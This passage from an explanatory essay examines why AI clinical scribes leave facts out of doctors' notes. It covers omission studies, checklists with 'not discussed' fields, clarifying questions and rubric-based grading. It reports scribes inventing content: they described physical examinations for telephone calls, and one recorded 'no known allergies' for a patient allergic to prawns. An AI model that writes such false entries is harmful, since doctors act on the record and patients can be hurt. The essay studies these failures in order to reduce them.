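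These studies used scribes from 2024 and early 2025. A newer one, *One note in three* (Fox and colleagues, 2026), tested three products on 142 consultations and found at least one verified failure in 31% of the 565 notes. The most common failures were missing or wrong information about allergies and medicines. Two of the products also described physical examinations in notes on telephone calls.

A model can't be blamed for every missing fact. Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, compared drafts from 3,000 real primary care visits with notes based on the patients' records. A language model then traced the cause of each missing fact:

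| Why the draft lacked the fact | Share |
|---|---|
| It was only in the patient's record | 32.9% |
| The doctor saw or measured it but did not say it aloud | 32.0% |
| It was in the transcript, but the drafting model left it out | 14.9% |
| The speakers only implied it | 11.2% |
| Other causes, including everyday wording and transcription errors | 9.0% |

With one standard prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 45.9% of the facts in the record-based notes and missed 54.1%. If 14.9% of the missed facts were its own omissions, it dropped only about 8% of the required facts. Covering the rest would have required better input. The next doctor to read the note will still lack those facts, even though they are not strictly omissions.

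### Deciding the required content in advance

Developers could write the list of required facts first, as they did for rule-based document planners, and give it to both the model and the checker. This is easiest when the text has a narrow, fixed purpose. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe on medication histories, which have set fields such as the medicine's name, strength and dosing directions. Of 2,160 entries, the scribe left out 10 and got 36 wrong. The fixed fields may help because a blank one is easy to notice, but the low omission rate could also be due to the task being much simpler than writing a full note.

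Requiring a field to be filled can lead to a false entry. In one of the wrong entries, the scribe recorded no known allergies for a patient who was allergic to prawns. Each field therefore needs to allow an answer such as "not discussed", much like the failure state that Sethi and colleagues gave their agent.

A fixed checklist can also reveal questions that nobody asked. If allergies never came up in a consultation, a list of facts taken from the transcript won't include them, and a note checked against that list will pass. A fixed checklist would produce "Allergies: not discussed", and the doctor could still ask. Hospitals already use rules in a similar way. Cohen and colleagues mention AutoDx, which sends doctors prewritten prompts based on the patient's record and cut queries from documentation staff by 50–60%.

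In one test, a language model wrote the questions and a simulated doctor, with access to the correct facts, answered in up to five words. Five questions raised coverage of the required facts only from 46.9% to 48.8%, probably because each answer could add so little. Five questions also raised the F1 score for diagnosis codes, which hospitals use for billing, from 31% to 44%. About 9% of questions made the result worse, often because the question was about something already in the note and the model introduced errors when it rewrote the text.

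The two tasks also needed different questions. Simple questions were enough for the notes, but the codes depended on details such as which side of the body was affected. A billing department and a doctor would therefore write different checklists, so the hospital has to decide whose needs come first or produce two texts.

Written criteria make such decisions more consistent. Fox and colleagues had two models grade how much certain details mattered, and the models agreed little more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A different pair that used a written rubric reached 0.66. Two clinicians who used the rubric on separate sets of findings matched the existing grades in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away. But consistent criteria can still be wrong. BT-45 applied its importance rules the same way every time and left the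 faulty sensors out of its text.

Exceptions like these are the main weakness of a fixed list. Experts can write a list for each of 14 simulated visits, as they did for Anderson and colleagues, but not for every consultation in a hospital. A general checklist will include medicines and allergies but probably not a trip to Vermont. Experts can add more conditions, such as asking about travel when a patient has an unexplained fever, but they have to think of each one, as with the breathing tube that BT-Nurse left out.

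Listing the facts in each transcript could catch some of these exceptions. In a check on consultations that Fox and colleagues had written themselves, models recovered 646 of the 650 facts the human authors had listed. A scribe could therefore use fixed fields for routine content and show the doctor a short list of other facts it left out of the note. The doctor would still have to notice that the trip mattered, but wouldn't have to remember that the patient mentioned it.
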